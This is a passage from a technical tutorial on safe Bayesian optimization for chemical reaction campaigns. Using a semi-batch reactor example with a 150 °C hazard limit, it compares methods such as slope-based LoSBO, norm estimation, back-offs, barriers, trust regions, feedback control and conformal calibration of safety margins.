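If the kernel with a prior standard deviation of 20 °C has a length scale of 10 °C in process temperature, the square root is 9.7 °C for conditions 5 °C apart. By setting $B$ to 2, the chemist assumes that the peak changes by at most 19 °C over this distance. If it actually rises by 60 °C, the norm is at least 6.2, about three times her limit. In the simulations, a norm limit four times too small led to violations in 13% of runs on the worst function.

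Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, expect norms to be largest in the unsafe regions. They illustrate this with a system whose distance from equilibrium is multiplied by a constant at each step. The system slowly returns to equilibrium if the constant is 0.9999, but moves away exponentially if it is 1.0001. The cool seed conditions of a chemical campaign are therefore the worst place to judge how strongly the hazard quantity varies.

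A decomposition reaction causes a further problem, because the calculated peak includes only the heat of the intended reaction. If the mixture starts to decompose at 145 °C, a cooling failure with a calculated peak of 147 °C would end much hotter. No run with working cooling would show this, so the measured data would look smooth while the true peak jumps. None of the repairs below can detect such a jump from the campaign's own data, so the chemist has to find the temperature at which decomposition starts in separate tests on small samples and set the hazard limit well below it.

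### Replacing the norm with a slope bound

LoSBO, which Fiedler and colleagues propose, doesn't use the norm for safety. It requires a slope bound $L$, which is the Lipschitz constant of the original SafeOpt, and a number $E$ that limits the size of any measurement error. Suppose a run at condition $x_i$ gave a measured peak of $y_i$. LoSBO then accepts a new condition $x$ if

$$y_i + E + L\,d(x_i, x) \le H,$$

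where $d$ is the distance between the two conditions and $H$ is the hazard limit. As with SafeOpt, the original rule has the signs reversed.

The proof takes one line. If $p$ is the true peak, then

$$p(x) \le p(x_i) + L\,d(x_i, x) \le y_i + E + L\,d(x_i, x) \le H.$$

The first step uses the slope bound, the second uses the error bound, and the third uses the acceptance rule. Since the seed conditions are safe by assumption and each new one is safe by this argument, the campaign contains no violations. This guarantee holds with certainty if $L$ and $E$ are right.

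The search still uses a Gaussian process to choose among the accepted conditions, but the model's errors can only slow the search. The chemist can refit the length scale or change the width factor mid-campaign without affecting safety. Systematic errors are also allowed if $E$ is large enough to include them. In the calorimeter study by Ubrich and colleagues, for example, an $E$ of 2 °C would have been far too small to cover the uncertainty about the conversion.

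Near the limit, noise can raise the measured peak of a safe run above 150 °C, which might trigger a costly emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling $E$ to prevent these false alarms.

In the comparison on 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, only 0.018% of its runs failed to start, and its final performance was 90.9%, better than any SafeOpt variant in the table. But Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope bound from the true function and added 10%, so the main assumption was practically certain to hold. There is also no proof that LoSBO finds the best reachable condition, and they suspect that it could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, though they saw none.

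In the running example, suppose we run LoSBO assuming that the peak rises by at most 20 °C per g/min of feed and that no measurement is wrong by more than 2 °C. If the measured peak is 135 °C at 5 g/min, the margin below the limit is 13 °C after allowing for measurement error, so LoSBO accepts feeds up to 5.65 g/min. If the true slope above 5 g/min is 60 °C per g/min and the measurement was exact, the peak at 5.65 g/min is 174 °C.

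A larger, more cautious $L$ requires more experiments. Suppose the true slope is 8 °C per g/min and the chemist starts from a measured 119 °C at 3 g/min. To reach a measured peak within 5 °C of the highest that LoSBO allows, she needs four steps with an $L$ of 20 and 13 with an $L$ of 60. LoSBO also cannot move from one solvent to another unless she can bound how much the peak differs between them, so each solvent may need its own seed run.

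Fiedler and colleagues suggest taking the slope bound from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation and judging it case by case. Tokmak and colleagues object that the slope and the noise bound are usually unknown, and that estimating a slope is about as hard as estimating a norm. Estimating the slope from experiments is also circular, because those experiments must already be safe.

For a chemist, the slope still has an important advantage over a norm, because she can calculate it from reaction kinetics, in degrees of peak temperature per gram per minute, and compare it with calorimetry.

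If the peak temperature varies continuously with the settings, $L$ only has to hold for conditions below the hazard limit. The proof still works if the peak changes more steeply above the limit, as it can near a runaway. On a straight line from $x_i$ to $x$, the peak would have to reach 150 °C before exceeding it, and up to that point the slope is at most $L$, so the peak cannot reach 150 °C within the accepted distance.

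The chemist can probably justify LoSBO if the hazard limit lies well below the steep region and she knows the kinetics. If the steepening begins at a peak of 140 °C, she needs to know the slope between 140 and 150 °C, where she has no data at the start.

### Estimating the norm from the data

Another approach keeps SafeOpt's band but estimates the norm bound $B$ instead of guessing it. The estimate can start from the norm of the model's mean curve, but this is usually lower than the true function's norm because a curve fitted to a few points is smoother than the function that produced them.

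In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) trained a neural network to predict the true norm from the norm of the mean curve and the density of the data. They checked the prediction against random curves that agree with the measurements up to noise but vary freely elsewhere. The predicted norm must be at least the average norm of these curves plus a margin for sampling error.

The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average over infinitely many such curves. According to the paper, this assumption can fail when the true norm is very large, the data are few, and the range allowed for the random hills is too small. A campaign approaching a runaway could easily meet all three conditions.

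In 2025, Tokmak and colleagues replaced the average with a ranking. They generate 1,000 random curves, sort them by norm, discard some of the largest and use the largest remaining norm as the limit. The argument resembles conformal prediction. If the true norm is another draw from the same source as the 1,000, it is unlikely to be among the few largest.

The published settings allow a 10% chance that the norm is too low and a 1% chance that the band fails for other reasons. The proven probability of a campaign without violations is then 0.9 × 0.99 = 89.1%, and this result holds with 99% confidence because it depends on the random curves. A chemist who wants 98% could set both tolerances to 1%. With 1,000 curves, she could then discard only the two largest, which would widen the band.

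The estimate was too low for two of 200 artificial functions. These functions were sums of random hills, like the curves used to produce the estimate, so the test favoured the method. The method never broke the limit in six simulated control tasks or in 30 trials on a real pendulum, while SafeOpt with a small guessed norm often did in the simulations.

Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that the stated probability is valid only if the random curves are a suitable prior for the reaction. The curves amount to a prior because the true function is fixed and nobody can draw from the source that produced it.

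Near a runaway, this is hard to justify. Smooth measurements at low peaks fix part of each random curve, and a computer fills in the rest from a range that the user chose. If almost none of the 1,000 curves turns sharply upward beyond the data, a reaction that does so is not a typical draw. To allow for such a reaction, the chemist would have to widen the range until many curves were that steep, which requires the same knowledge of the slope as LoSBO.

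Both methods also estimate separate norms for small regions around past queries, which lets the optimizer explore faster where the function is smooth. This is reasonable in the middle of the safe set, but a region around an edge query can include untested conditions on the steep side, while the measurements come only from the accepted side.

### Learning the prior from earlier reactions

A laboratory that has optimized several similar reactions can use their data to choose the model for the next one. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) learn the mean and kernel of a Gaussian process prior from earlier tasks. Where the earlier data are too sparse, the learned prior falls back on a standard kernel. They set that kernel by looking for the narrowest confidence bands that still contain the true values as often as stated. On benchmark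 functions and a high-precision motion system, their method found good settings with fewer queries and without compromising safety.

Using earlier tasks to set the confidence band assumes that they represent the new one, for example because all of them are independent draws from the same random process. That is plausible for one machine under different loads. It is less plausible for different chemical reactions. Ten esterifications would be poor evidence about a nitration, and even a small change in a molecule can introduce a decomposition that none of the earlier mixtures had.

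Even for closely related reactions, earlier data from safe campaigns contain mostly conditions that an optimizer accepted, and few or none from the steep region beyond the limit. A prior learned from these data can make the new model predict with high confidence that the peak always rises gently. That would overestimate smoothness, which Rothfuss and colleagues warn may lead to violations.

The chemist could justify a learned prior near a runaway only if some of the earlier data came from the steep region, for instance from simulations or small-scale calorimetry. Without such data, she can still use the earlier reactions to check the $L$ she chose for LoSBO. If any of them shows a slope steeper than $L$, even at low peaks, then $L$ is probably too small for a similar reaction.

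## Choose how far to stay from the limit

If the chemist doubts that the confidence band is wide enough, she can add a back-off, which is extra distance between the chosen conditions and the hazard limit. A fixed back-off lowers the risk but doesn't remove the selection effect, because the optimizer moves to the edge of the smaller estimated safe set and still tends to select conditions whose peak the model underpredicts.

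### What a third standard deviation achieves

In the running example, the chemist could require three standard deviations between the prediction and the 150 °C limit instead of two, which would move the edge from a predicted 140 °C to 135 °C. The table shows the effect on output and risk for one fixed solvent and for the best-looking of ten equivalent solvents.

| Margin | Edge | Output (g/h) | Fixed solvent, model right | Fixed solvent, errors doubled | Best of ten, model right | Best of ten, errors doubled |
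|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD | 140 °C | 91 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 20.6% | 82.2% |
| 3 SD | 135 °C | 85 | 0.13% | 6.7% | 1.3% | 50% |
| 4 SD | 130 °C | 78 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 0.03% | 20.6% |

If the model is right, the third standard deviation cuts the risk in a fixed solvent by a factor of 17. If the true errors are twice as large as stated, it cuts the risk only from 15.9% to 6.7%. The extra distance therefore reduces the risk by a smaller factor when the model is wrong, which is when the chemist most needs the protection. In both cases it lowers output by about 6 g of product per hour.

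Widening the margin to four standard deviations would bring the risk in a fixed solvent back to 2.3% even with doubled errors, but it would reduce output by 13 g per hour, or 14%. With the same margin and doubled errors, the solvent that looks best out of ten would still have a risk of 20.6%. Whatever the margin, that solvent's true peak averages 7.7 °C above the prediction if the model is right and 15.4 °C above it if the errors are doubled.

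A margin counted in standard deviations also shrinks as data accumulate. Late in a campaign, the stated standard deviation at the edge may be only 1 °C, so a margin of three standard deviations allows for an error of only 3 °C. More data will not correct a heat-flow sensor that reads low. The chemist should therefore also set a minimum margin in degrees, based on errors of this kind.

### Stricter calibration levels

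With split conformal prediction, the obvious way to widen the margin is to raise the coverage target. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind and colleagues tried this on the methane reactor with a constant margin. The table shows how many of the optimizer's chosen conditions the margin covered, as a range over five runs.

| Coverage target | Formula as model | Neural network as model |
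|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53–71% | 19–60% |
| 95% | 58–78% | 46–74% |
| 98% | 63–80% | 46–84% |
| 99% | 100% | 76–96% |

At the 99% target, the formula's margin covered every chosen condition, but the average objective value was 19.9% to 25.7% worse than at 90%. The network's coverage was still 3 to 23 percentage points below the target, and its average objective value was 3.3% to 11.8% worse than at 90%.

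Most of the formula's improvement and most of its downside came in the last step, from 98% to 99%. At high coverage levels, the margin is one of the few largest calibration errors, so a single badly predicted point can change it a lot. A chemist who wants 99% coverage needs at least 99 random calibration runs. With exactly 99, her margin is the largest error among them.

Thind and colleagues also compared several methods at equal loss of objective value on three simulated benchmarks. Adding a constant to the margin left violations in 34 to 44% of optimizations at the smallest budget and in 20 to 26% at the largest, which was four times the smallest. These rates include objectives aimed at the model's weak spots, so an ordinary campaign may have fewer violations. The results still suggest that a uniform margin is an inefficient way to reduce violations, because it gives up output everywhere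 to protect against errors in a few places. Margins fitted to the optimizer's choices usually led to fewer violations for the same loss.

### Back-offs from slope and noise

The distance can instead depend on how steeply the hazard quantity changes. Bunin, in *Constraint Back-Offs for Safe, Sufficient Excitation*, calculates how far inside the limit a run must lie so that small changes to its settings can't cause a violation. Let $p(x)$ be the true peak temperature, $x^*$ the settings of the current base run, and $\kappa_i$ the steepest slope of the peak in setting $i$. By the same slope argument as in LoSBO, any new settings within a distance $\delta$ of the base run satisfy

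$$p(x) \le p(x^*) + \sum_i \kappa_i |x_i - x_i^*| \le p(x^*) + \delta\,\|\kappa\|,$$

where $\|\kappa\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. A back-off of $\delta\|\kappa\|$ is therefore enough. Because the measured peak of the base run contains noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, Bunin adds another $3\sigma$.

Bunin builds this into evolutionary operation, a method the statistician George Box introduced in 1957 for improving industrial processes in small steps. The procedure raises and lowers each setting by $\delta$ around the base run and fits a straight line to the results. It then chooses a new base run from the runs that are far enough inside the limit. Bunin also takes the slopes from the fitted line and adds $6\sqrt{2}\,\sigma/(2\delta)$ to them. Half of this allowance covers noise in the slope estimate, and half covers the chance that the slope is steeper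 around the next base run.

Suppose the chemist varies feed rate and process temperature, each by 5% of its range. The peak changes by 40 °C over the full range of feed rates and by 30 °C over that of process temperatures, and the noise is 1 °C. If she knew these slopes exactly, the back-off would be 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 °C. Bunin's allowance for uncertainty in the slopes raises it to 8.5 °C, and measurement noise adds another 3 °C. A base run must therefore have a measured peak of 138.5 °C or less. Taking smaller steps hardly helps, because the allowance for the slopes grows as the steps shrink.

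Bunin tested the procedure on three simulated processes with two settings each and saw no violations. In one of them, the Williams–Otto plant with a limit on a harmful by-product, he also tried removing the slope back-off and keeping only the allowance for measurement noise. The search then violated the limit repeatedly on its way to the optimum. In a continuous reactor with two feeds, the full back-off stopped the search well short of the best conditions. Gradually reducing both the step size and the noise brought all three searches close to their optimum. In a laboratory, reducing the noise to a fifth by averaging would take 25 runs of every condition.

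This back-off needs no Gaussian process, but the estimated slopes have to hold for the next step. The allowance for a steeper slope also depends on measurement noise, not on the chemistry. In the example, the feed-rate slope could be about three times as steep as estimated before it exceeded the value used in the back-off. With a sensor ten times as precise, it could be only about 20% steeper than estimated. Near a possible runaway, the chemist should therefore take the slope from reaction kinetics. Bunin also reports that another of his solvers, which estimates the slopes from both prior knowledge and data, still sometimes violates constraints.

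### A penalty for coming close

Krishnamoorthy and Doyle (2022), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods*, add a barrier to the acquisition function, which is a penalty that grows without limit toward the edge of the estimated safe set. For a hazard that must stay below $H$, the optimizer maximizes

$$a(x) + \tau \ln\big(H - h(x)\big),$$

where $a(x)$ is any acquisition score, $h(x)$ is the upper end of the confidence band, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the barrier. The logarithm exists only where $h(x)$ is below $H$, so every query lies inside the estimated safe set.

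If the score is the predicted output, then at the best condition the output gained from one more degree equals the increase in the penalty. The distance from the edge is therefore $H - h(x) = \tau/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the hazard limit. With the running example's multiplier of 1.25 g per hour per degree and $\tau = 5$ g per hour, the optimizer stays 4 °C inside the edge. If another degree gained four times as much output, it would stay only 1 °C inside. The barrier therefore leaves the smallest distance where approaching the limit would increase output the most.

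Ordinary interior-point methods reduce $\tau$ during the search, so even this distance eventually disappears. As with SafeOpt, the safety proof relies entirely on the confidence band. If the band is too narrow, the barrier starts in the wrong place.

Krishnamoorthy and Doyle used the method on a small artificial problem with two constraints, where it found the optimum without violating either one. They also applied it to mealtime insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes, where a dose of zero can be the safe starting point. *ECCBO* (Krishnamoorthy, 2024) describes earlier tests on the Williams–Otto reactor, in which the barrier method avoided unsafe settings that an ordinary constrained optimizer often chose. It also notes that the barrier method needed a carefully calibrated Gaussian process for every constraint.

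*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization* combines a barrier with stochastic gradient descent, which moves in small steps along noisy slope estimates. The method adapts the length of each step and has its own safety proof. It is designed for problems with many settings and large data sets, which few chemical campaigns have.

### Staying near tested conditions

A trust region is a zone around the current best run that must contain the next query. It limits the distance from past data instead of the distance from the hazard limit. Suppose a nearly noise-free run has established the peak at one process temperature, and the kernel has a length scale of 10 °C. If the kernel is right, the standard deviation of the predicted peak falls from 5 °C to 1 °C or less within 2 °C of that run. Neighbouring conditions also have similar errors, so the optimizer has fewer optimistic errors to choose from.

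Petsagkourakis, Chachuat and del Rio-Chanona (2021), in *Safe Real-Time Optimization using Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Processes*, combine a trust region with a margin that does not assume bell-shaped errors. The margin comes from the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the chance that a quantity exceeds its mean by $r$ or more standard deviations is at most $1/(1+r^2)$. For a risk $\alpha$, the margin is therefore

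$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

standard deviations. A 10% risk requires three, and a 2% risk requires seven. In the running example, seven standard deviations would put the edge at a predicted 115 °C and reduce the output from 91 to about 48 g per hour. Users often choose a smaller $r$ to avoid this loss, but Petsagkourakis and colleagues point out that this voids the guarantee.

Even the large margin works only if the model's mean and standard deviation are right. Petsagkourakis and colleagues show this with a simple curve, $x \sin x$, and a few data points. A band of almost ten standard deviations should contain the true value with 99% probability, but the model's predictions were too poor for this to hold. They introduce the trust region to keep the optimizer out of places where the model predicts this poorly.

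They tested the combination on a simulated bioreactor in which a blue-green bacterium produces a pigment. The optimizer chose the light and nitrate feed for six stages of each batch, 12 settings in all. Each constraint had to hold with 90% probability. Gaussian processes used measurements to correct rough predictions from a simplified process model. The complete method had the fewest violations. Without the trust region, output rose quickly, but violations were frequent and large because the Gaussian processes were overconfident. Without the process model, violations stayed fairly rare but progress was much slower. The study plots these results without giving violation counts, so they support the ranking but not a specific estimate of the risk.

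The trust region grows when the optimizer takes a full step and the objective improves about as much as predicted, so an accurate output model can enlarge the region even when the safety model is wrong. Only an actual violation counts against the safety model. A chemist could also shrink the region whenever a measured peak is more than two standard deviations above its prediction. With the edge at 115 °C, this would reveal an overconfident model long before a run reached 150 °C.

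Staying near the data is also not enough if the data include unsafe conditions. Thind and colleagues tested a trust region made of the convex hull of the training data, which contains every weighted average of the tested conditions. Violations still occurred in 4.5% to 31.5% of optimizations on the methane reactor and in 5.5% to 20% on the Williams–Otto plant. The training data for methane came from the whole range of settings, so the hull could include unsafe designs. A hull around only safe runs would probably lead to fewer violations, but it would also stop the search from expanding.

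### Let a controller find the edge

All the methods so far choose the settings and then rely on a calculation to predict how hazardous the result will be. In ECCBO, which Krishnamoorthy developed for continuous processes, the optimizer instead chooses a target value for the hazard quantity, and a feedback controller adjusts a setting until the measured value matches it. Because the optimizer can only choose targets on the safe side of the limit, it can't select an unsafe steady state. This holds for any acquisition function, and even if the Gaussian process for the objective is wrong, because ECCBO doesn't use a statistical model of the constraint.

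The guarantee assumes perfect control, meaning that the process always settles at its target, and it ignores what happens on the way. In a simulation of the Williams–Otto reactor, one controller used the reactor temperature to hold the concentration of a by-product at its target, and another used the feed rate of one raw material to hold the concentration of an unreacted material. The optimizer could set these targets as high as the limits, which were 8% for the by-product and 12% for the unreacted material. After ten hours, the inflow of the other raw material nearly doubled, and the concentration of the unreacted material temporarily exceeded its limit. The optimizer then found that the best target for that concentration was exactly 12%. When the inflow returned to its original value, the optimizer reached the earlier optimum in one step, because it already had data for that case.

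A temporary violation may be harmless when the limit is on product purity, but it matters when the limit is on the peak temperature after a cooling failure, because the cooling can fail at any moment. The chemist should therefore cap the target below 150 °C to leave room for overshoot and sensor error. *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Ahmed and colleagues that searches for targets that still work when the controller misses them slightly. In case studies, the method substantially reduced violations compared with ordinary optimization.

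The idea also applies to a semi-batch reactor, even though it has no steady state. In the calorimeter experiment by Ubrich and colleagues, a computer controlled the feed pump to keep the calculated peak just below its limit. An optimizer could choose the target peak, the process temperature and the solvent, and leave the feed to this controller. If a solvent runs hotter than expected, the controller feeds more slowly, so a wrong prediction reduces the amount of product instead of causing a violation.

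Some of the selection effect remains, because the optimizer can still favour conditions where the measurement is wrong. If the chemist enters too high a heat capacity for one of ten solvents, the calculated peak will be too low, the controller will feed too fast, and the solvent will look unusually productive. An independent check of the heat balance in that solvent would catch the error, but more runs with the same wrong value would not.

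### Which method suits which laboratory

| Method | What has to be right | When it suits a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Larger margin or stricter level | Rough size of the model's errors where the optimizer samples | A few degrees cost little output |
| Slope back-off | Local slope and measurement noise | Few settings, precise measurements, small steps from a known recipe |
| Barrier | Confidence band | The chemist has already checked the band near the limit |
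| Trust region with a chance constraint | Mean and standard deviation near past runs | Many continuous settings and at least a rough process model |
| Feedback control | Sensor, hazard calculation and controller | The hazard can be measured during the run, and some setting lowers it quickly |

In the running example, feedback control is the best starting point because the chemist can calculate the peak from heat release during the feed and stop the feed at once. She can add a trust region for process temperature and concentration, which the controller does not adjust. A laboratory that learns the hazard quantity only from an analysis after the run cannot use feedback control, so a trust region with a minimum distance in degrees is more practical.

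The right distance also depends on what the extra output is worth, which an optimizer cannot judge, so Stricker and colleagues let an expert choose. Their software calculates the predicted output, the model's uncertainty and the probability of meeting the constraints for each candidate. It then displays the candidates that no other candidate beats on all three. A chemist could see from this display that the last 6 g per hour raises the estimated risk from 0.13% to 2.3%, and decide that it isn't worth it. The displayed probabilities come from the safety model, so an overconfident model would make the extra output look safer than it is.

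## Calibrate the safety margin on the optimizer's own choices

Every back-off described so far depends on something the chemist must know in advance, such as the size of the model's errors or the slope of the peak temperature. She could instead let the optimizer choose conditions, check how many of them are unsafe, and adjust the margin until violations are rare enough. This margin accounts for the selection effect without anyone having to calculate it, because the data come from the optimizer's own choices. But collecting those data involves running some unsafe experiments, which a laboratory may not be able to tolerate.

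### Certify a fixed margin

In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind and colleagues certify a margin by counting violations. They fix the model, the margin and the solver, then have the solver find the best accepted condition for each of 300 new objectives. They use a simulator to count how many of these conditions violate the true limit.

If the objectives are independent random draws, the number of violations among $n$ choices follows a binomial distribution. After $v$ violations, the upper bound on the risk is the value $U$ that solves

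$$\sum_{i=0}^{v} \binom{n}{i}\, U^i (1-U)^{n-i} = \varepsilon.$$

If the true risk were $U$, the probability of a count of $v$ or fewer would be $\varepsilon$. The margin passes if $U$ is at most the target risk.

Thind and colleagues had 40 margins to test against a target violation rate of 12%. To keep the chance of any wrong certificate at 5% or less, they gave each margin an $\varepsilon$ of 5%/40, or 0.125%. A margin then passes with at most 19 violations in 300, an observed rate of 6.3%. By the same formula, a chemist who tests a single margin with 95% confidence could accept up to 26 violations.

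Thind and colleagues compared five margin shapes, from a constant one to the scaled margin of Ovalle and colleagues. They scaled all five to lose the same objective value on average, picked the shape with the fewest violations on 300 objectives, and certified it on 300 others. The separate set is necessary because picking the lowest count favours lucky counts, just as picking the best-looking solvent favours lucky predictions. The constant shape had the fewest violations in 22 of 24 cases on the methane reactor, but in none on the Williams–Otto plant.

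Of the 40 margins, 28 passed certification and 12 failed. Thind and colleagues rechecked 30 of the 40 on 200 new objectives each. The 22 that had passed had violation rates of up to 5.0%, and the 8 that had failed had rates of 13% to 20%. They also repeated the certification of all 40 margins on new objectives and reached the same decision for 39. The exception had 18 violations the first time and 28 the second.

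These results agree with the theory but are a weak test of it. None of the rechecked margins had an observed rate between 5% and 13%, so probably none had a true risk just above 12%, where a wrong certificate is most likely. For margins like that, we have to rely on the mathematical proof.

One certificate took 1,800 simulator calls, 1,500 to compare the five shapes and 300 for the final count. A laboratory running two experiments a day would need almost two and a half years to do as many. A chemist who chooses one shape in advance needs only the final count, but a 2% target is much harder to certify than 12%. Even with no violations in 300 choices, the bound in this study was 2.2%, so none of the 40 margins could have met a 2% target. To certify a single margin at 2% with 95% confidence, she needs 149 choices without a violation. A margin with a true risk of 1% would pass that test only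 22% of the time, and one with a true risk of 0.1% would pass 86% of the time.

The certificate also applies only to the exact procedure Thind and colleagues tested. A different solver, or the same solver with more starting points, may choose different conditions and needs a new certificate. If one in ten future objectives is of a kind the test did not include, the risk can rise by up to ten percentage points.

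### Does a fitted margin cost less?

Thind and colleagues also tried a more elaborate correction that adds margin where the model's predictions have been wrong. They fitted a smooth function to lie above about 90% of the remaining errors, then compared this correction with other methods at the same average loss of objective value. The correction had fewer or equal violations in 57 of 62 comparisons, and significantly fewer in 53. The table shows violation rates at the largest of three levels of average loss, which matches the loss from Ovalle and colleagues' scaled margin at its published setting.

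| Method | Methane | Williams–Otto | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted correction | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Scaled margin | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| Scaled margin, retrained on the correction's extra data | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Vote among five models | 27% | 20% | 7% |

The third row shows how much of the gain comes from data alone. Retraining the scaled margin on conditions at the edge removed most of its violations on methane but made almost no difference on Hanoi, where the model was already very accurate. The vote among five models did slightly better than the fitted correction there.

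This is evidence only for the correction, because Thind and colleagues left the certificate out of the comparison. At the smallest budget, the correction's average violation rates were 42%, 18% and 35%, all above the 12% target. The correction also needed the true constraint at 100 of the optimizer's choices and at 2,000 further points close to the edge. A simulator can evaluate those 2,000 points, but hardly any chemist would run that many experiments near the edge.

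### Widen the margin after each violation

A campaign refits its safety model after every query, so a certificate for a fixed model expires at once. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, adjust the margin during the campaign instead. Their method keeps a caution score $c_t$, which determines the width factor $\beta_t$ of the confidence band:

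$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \eta\,(e_t - a), \qquad \beta_t = \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1 + \min(\max(c_t, 0), 1)}{2}\right).$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if query $t$ was a violation and 0 if not, $\eta$ sets the speed of the adjustment, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A score of 0.954 gives the usual two standard deviations. The band has no width at a score of 0 or less and is infinitely wide at a score of 1 or more, where the optimizer may use only the seed conditions.

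The internal target $a$ depends on the permitted violation rate $\alpha$ and the number of queries $T$:

$$a = \frac{1}{T-1}\left(T\alpha - 1 - \frac{1 - c_1}{\eta}\right).$$

Suppose the chemist plans 50 queries, permits 10% violations, starts with a margin of two standard deviations and sets $\eta$ to 2, as Zhang and colleagues did in most of their tests. The internal target is then 8.1%. Each safe query lowers the score by 0.16, and each violation raises it by 1.84. With a model standard deviation of 5 °C, the edge starts at a predicted 140 °C. If the first six queries are safe, it moves to 143.7, 145.5, 146.9, 148.0, 149.1 and then 150 °C. No margin is left at that point, and about half of the queries at the edge would be violations even if the model were right. After a violation, the next six queries can only repeat seed conditions. The band then returns at 1.4 standard deviations and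 starts to narrow again.

The method keeps narrowing the band until a violation occurs, so it doesn't settle on a good margin. Smaller values of $\eta$ only slow the narrowing.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Since no violation can happen while the score is 1 or more, the score can never exceed $1 + \eta(1-a)$. Therefore

$$\frac{\text{violations}}{T} = a + \frac{c_{T+1} - c_1}{\eta T} \le a + \frac{1 + \eta(1-a) - c_1}{\eta T} = \alpha.$$

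This argument requires only that the seed conditions are safe and that the chemist recognizes every violation. It makes no assumptions about the kernel, the norm or the shape of the errors. But she can learn little about the margin from the guarantee, because she could get the same guarantee with any optimizer by counting violations and returning to the seed conditions after the fifth. Unlike this counting rule, the update usually spreads the violations out.

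A 2% limit over 50 queries allows one violation. The internal target is then slightly negative, so the band never narrows, even after a safe query. With $\eta$ at 2, one violation confines the rest of the campaign to the seed conditions. With much slower updates, a second violation could follow, because the proof requires a nonnegative internal target and so does not apply here.

Measurement noise can hide a violation, so Zhang and colleagues also give a version that counts a run as unsafe if its measurement comes too close to the limit. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the chemist wants 90% confidence that the violation rate over 50 queries stays within its target. She then has to count every measured peak above 144.3 °C as a violation. The paper also gives a way to estimate the noise from repeated measurements, but for these settings it would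 take more than 78,000 repeats, so in practice she has to assume a noise distribution.

Zhang and colleagues tested this version on a simulated plug-flow reactor, a tube through which the reacting mixture flows. The optimizer chose temperature and pH to maximize yield over 50 queries. The new method met its target at every noise level. SafeOpt, with a guessed limit on the norm, met the target only when the noise was large, because its band widens with the noise.

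A condition counted as unsafe in this test if its selectivity, the share of converted material that becomes the desired product, was lower than its yield. This constraint has nothing to do with heat or pressure and is best seen as a mathematical test case, because yield is usually defined as selectivity times conversion and so can't exceed selectivity. The targets in the paper's artificial tests were 10% to 30%, far above what a chemist would accept for a hazard.

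### When nobody can observe the hazard quantity

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* extends the method to limits that depend on something nobody observes. A new treatment, for example, may have to be at least nearly as good as the standard one would have been for the same patient. The method replaces the unobserved outcome with a bound from split conformal prediction, which fails with probability $\varepsilon$, and tightens the permitted violation rate to

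$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha - \varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon}.$$

With a total of 5% and an $\varepsilon$ of 1%, about 4% remains for the online method, but only 1% remains if there are four estimated quantities at 1% each. On the same reactor simulator, with ten random seeds and a 10% target, the method stayed below its permitted rate. Most of the violations it flagged were false alarms, because the bound on the standard outcome was cautious. When the permitted loss against the standard was small, the optimizer often reverted to the standard recipe.

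In the paper, the estimate concerns a standard recipe that the optimizer does not choose, so calibration on earlier runs of that recipe remains valid. A chemist might want to use the same extension for the peak temperature after a cooling failure, which is also an estimate. But that peak is calculated for the condition the optimizer has just chosen, so a conformal bound on its error would suffer from the selection effect again.

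The paper also warns that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk applications. A peak of 151 °C and a peak of 210 °C both count as one violation.

### Reweight old experiments

Reweighting is meant to allow the reuse of experiments that the optimizer did not choose. Suppose half of the chemist's calibration runs were cool and half were hot, and the optimizer picks hot conditions 90% of the time. If she counts each hot run 1.8 times and each cool run 0.2 times, the weighted runs match the optimizer's mix of hot and cool conditions. These weights are likelihood ratios, the probability of a condition under the new selection method divided by its probability under the old one.

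Fannjiang and colleagues used such weights in 2022 for one round of model-based design, and Prinster and colleagues extended them to many rounds in 2024. Both methods provide valid bands for a fixed policy, a rule that gives each condition a probability of being queried next. The guarantee no longer holds if the chemist uses the bands to decide which policy to run because, as in the ten-solvent problem, she would tend to pick a policy whose risk the data happen to understate.

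As explained earlier, no valid weights exist for choices that lie exactly on the edge, so reweighting fails even if only some of the choices lie there. In the certification study by Thind and colleagues, 64% of the choices on methane and 70% on Williams–Otto lay within a millionth of the edge.

Randomizing the choice solves this problem, because every ratio exists if both the old and the new policy give every condition some probability. But a ratio can still be very large. If a condition made up 1% of the old runs and the optimizer now picks it 60% of the time, each of those old runs counts 60 times, and the estimated risk depends on a handful of experiments.

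Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, therefore limit how far the new policy may depart from a known safe one. With a cap $b$, the policy that they run is

$$\pi_b(x) \propto \min\big(\pi_{\text{opt}}(x),\; b\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(x)\big).$$

In an invented example, a chemist's safe policy varies the feed rate at random while other settings also vary. Violations occur in 1% of runs at 5 g/min, 10% at 6 g/min and none at slower feeds.

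| Feed rate | Safe policy | Optimizer's policy | Capped at $b = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 g/min | 50% | 5% | 13% |
| 4 g/min | 30% | 10% | 26% |
| 5 g/min | 15% | 25% | 46% |
| 6 g/min | 5% | 60% | 15% |
| Risk per run | 0.65% | 6.25% | 2.0% |

The cap keeps most of the shift toward faster feeds but reduces use of the fastest one, which the safe policy rarely used. The average feed with the cap is 4.6 g/min, compared with 3.75 under the safe policy and 5.4 under the optimizer's.

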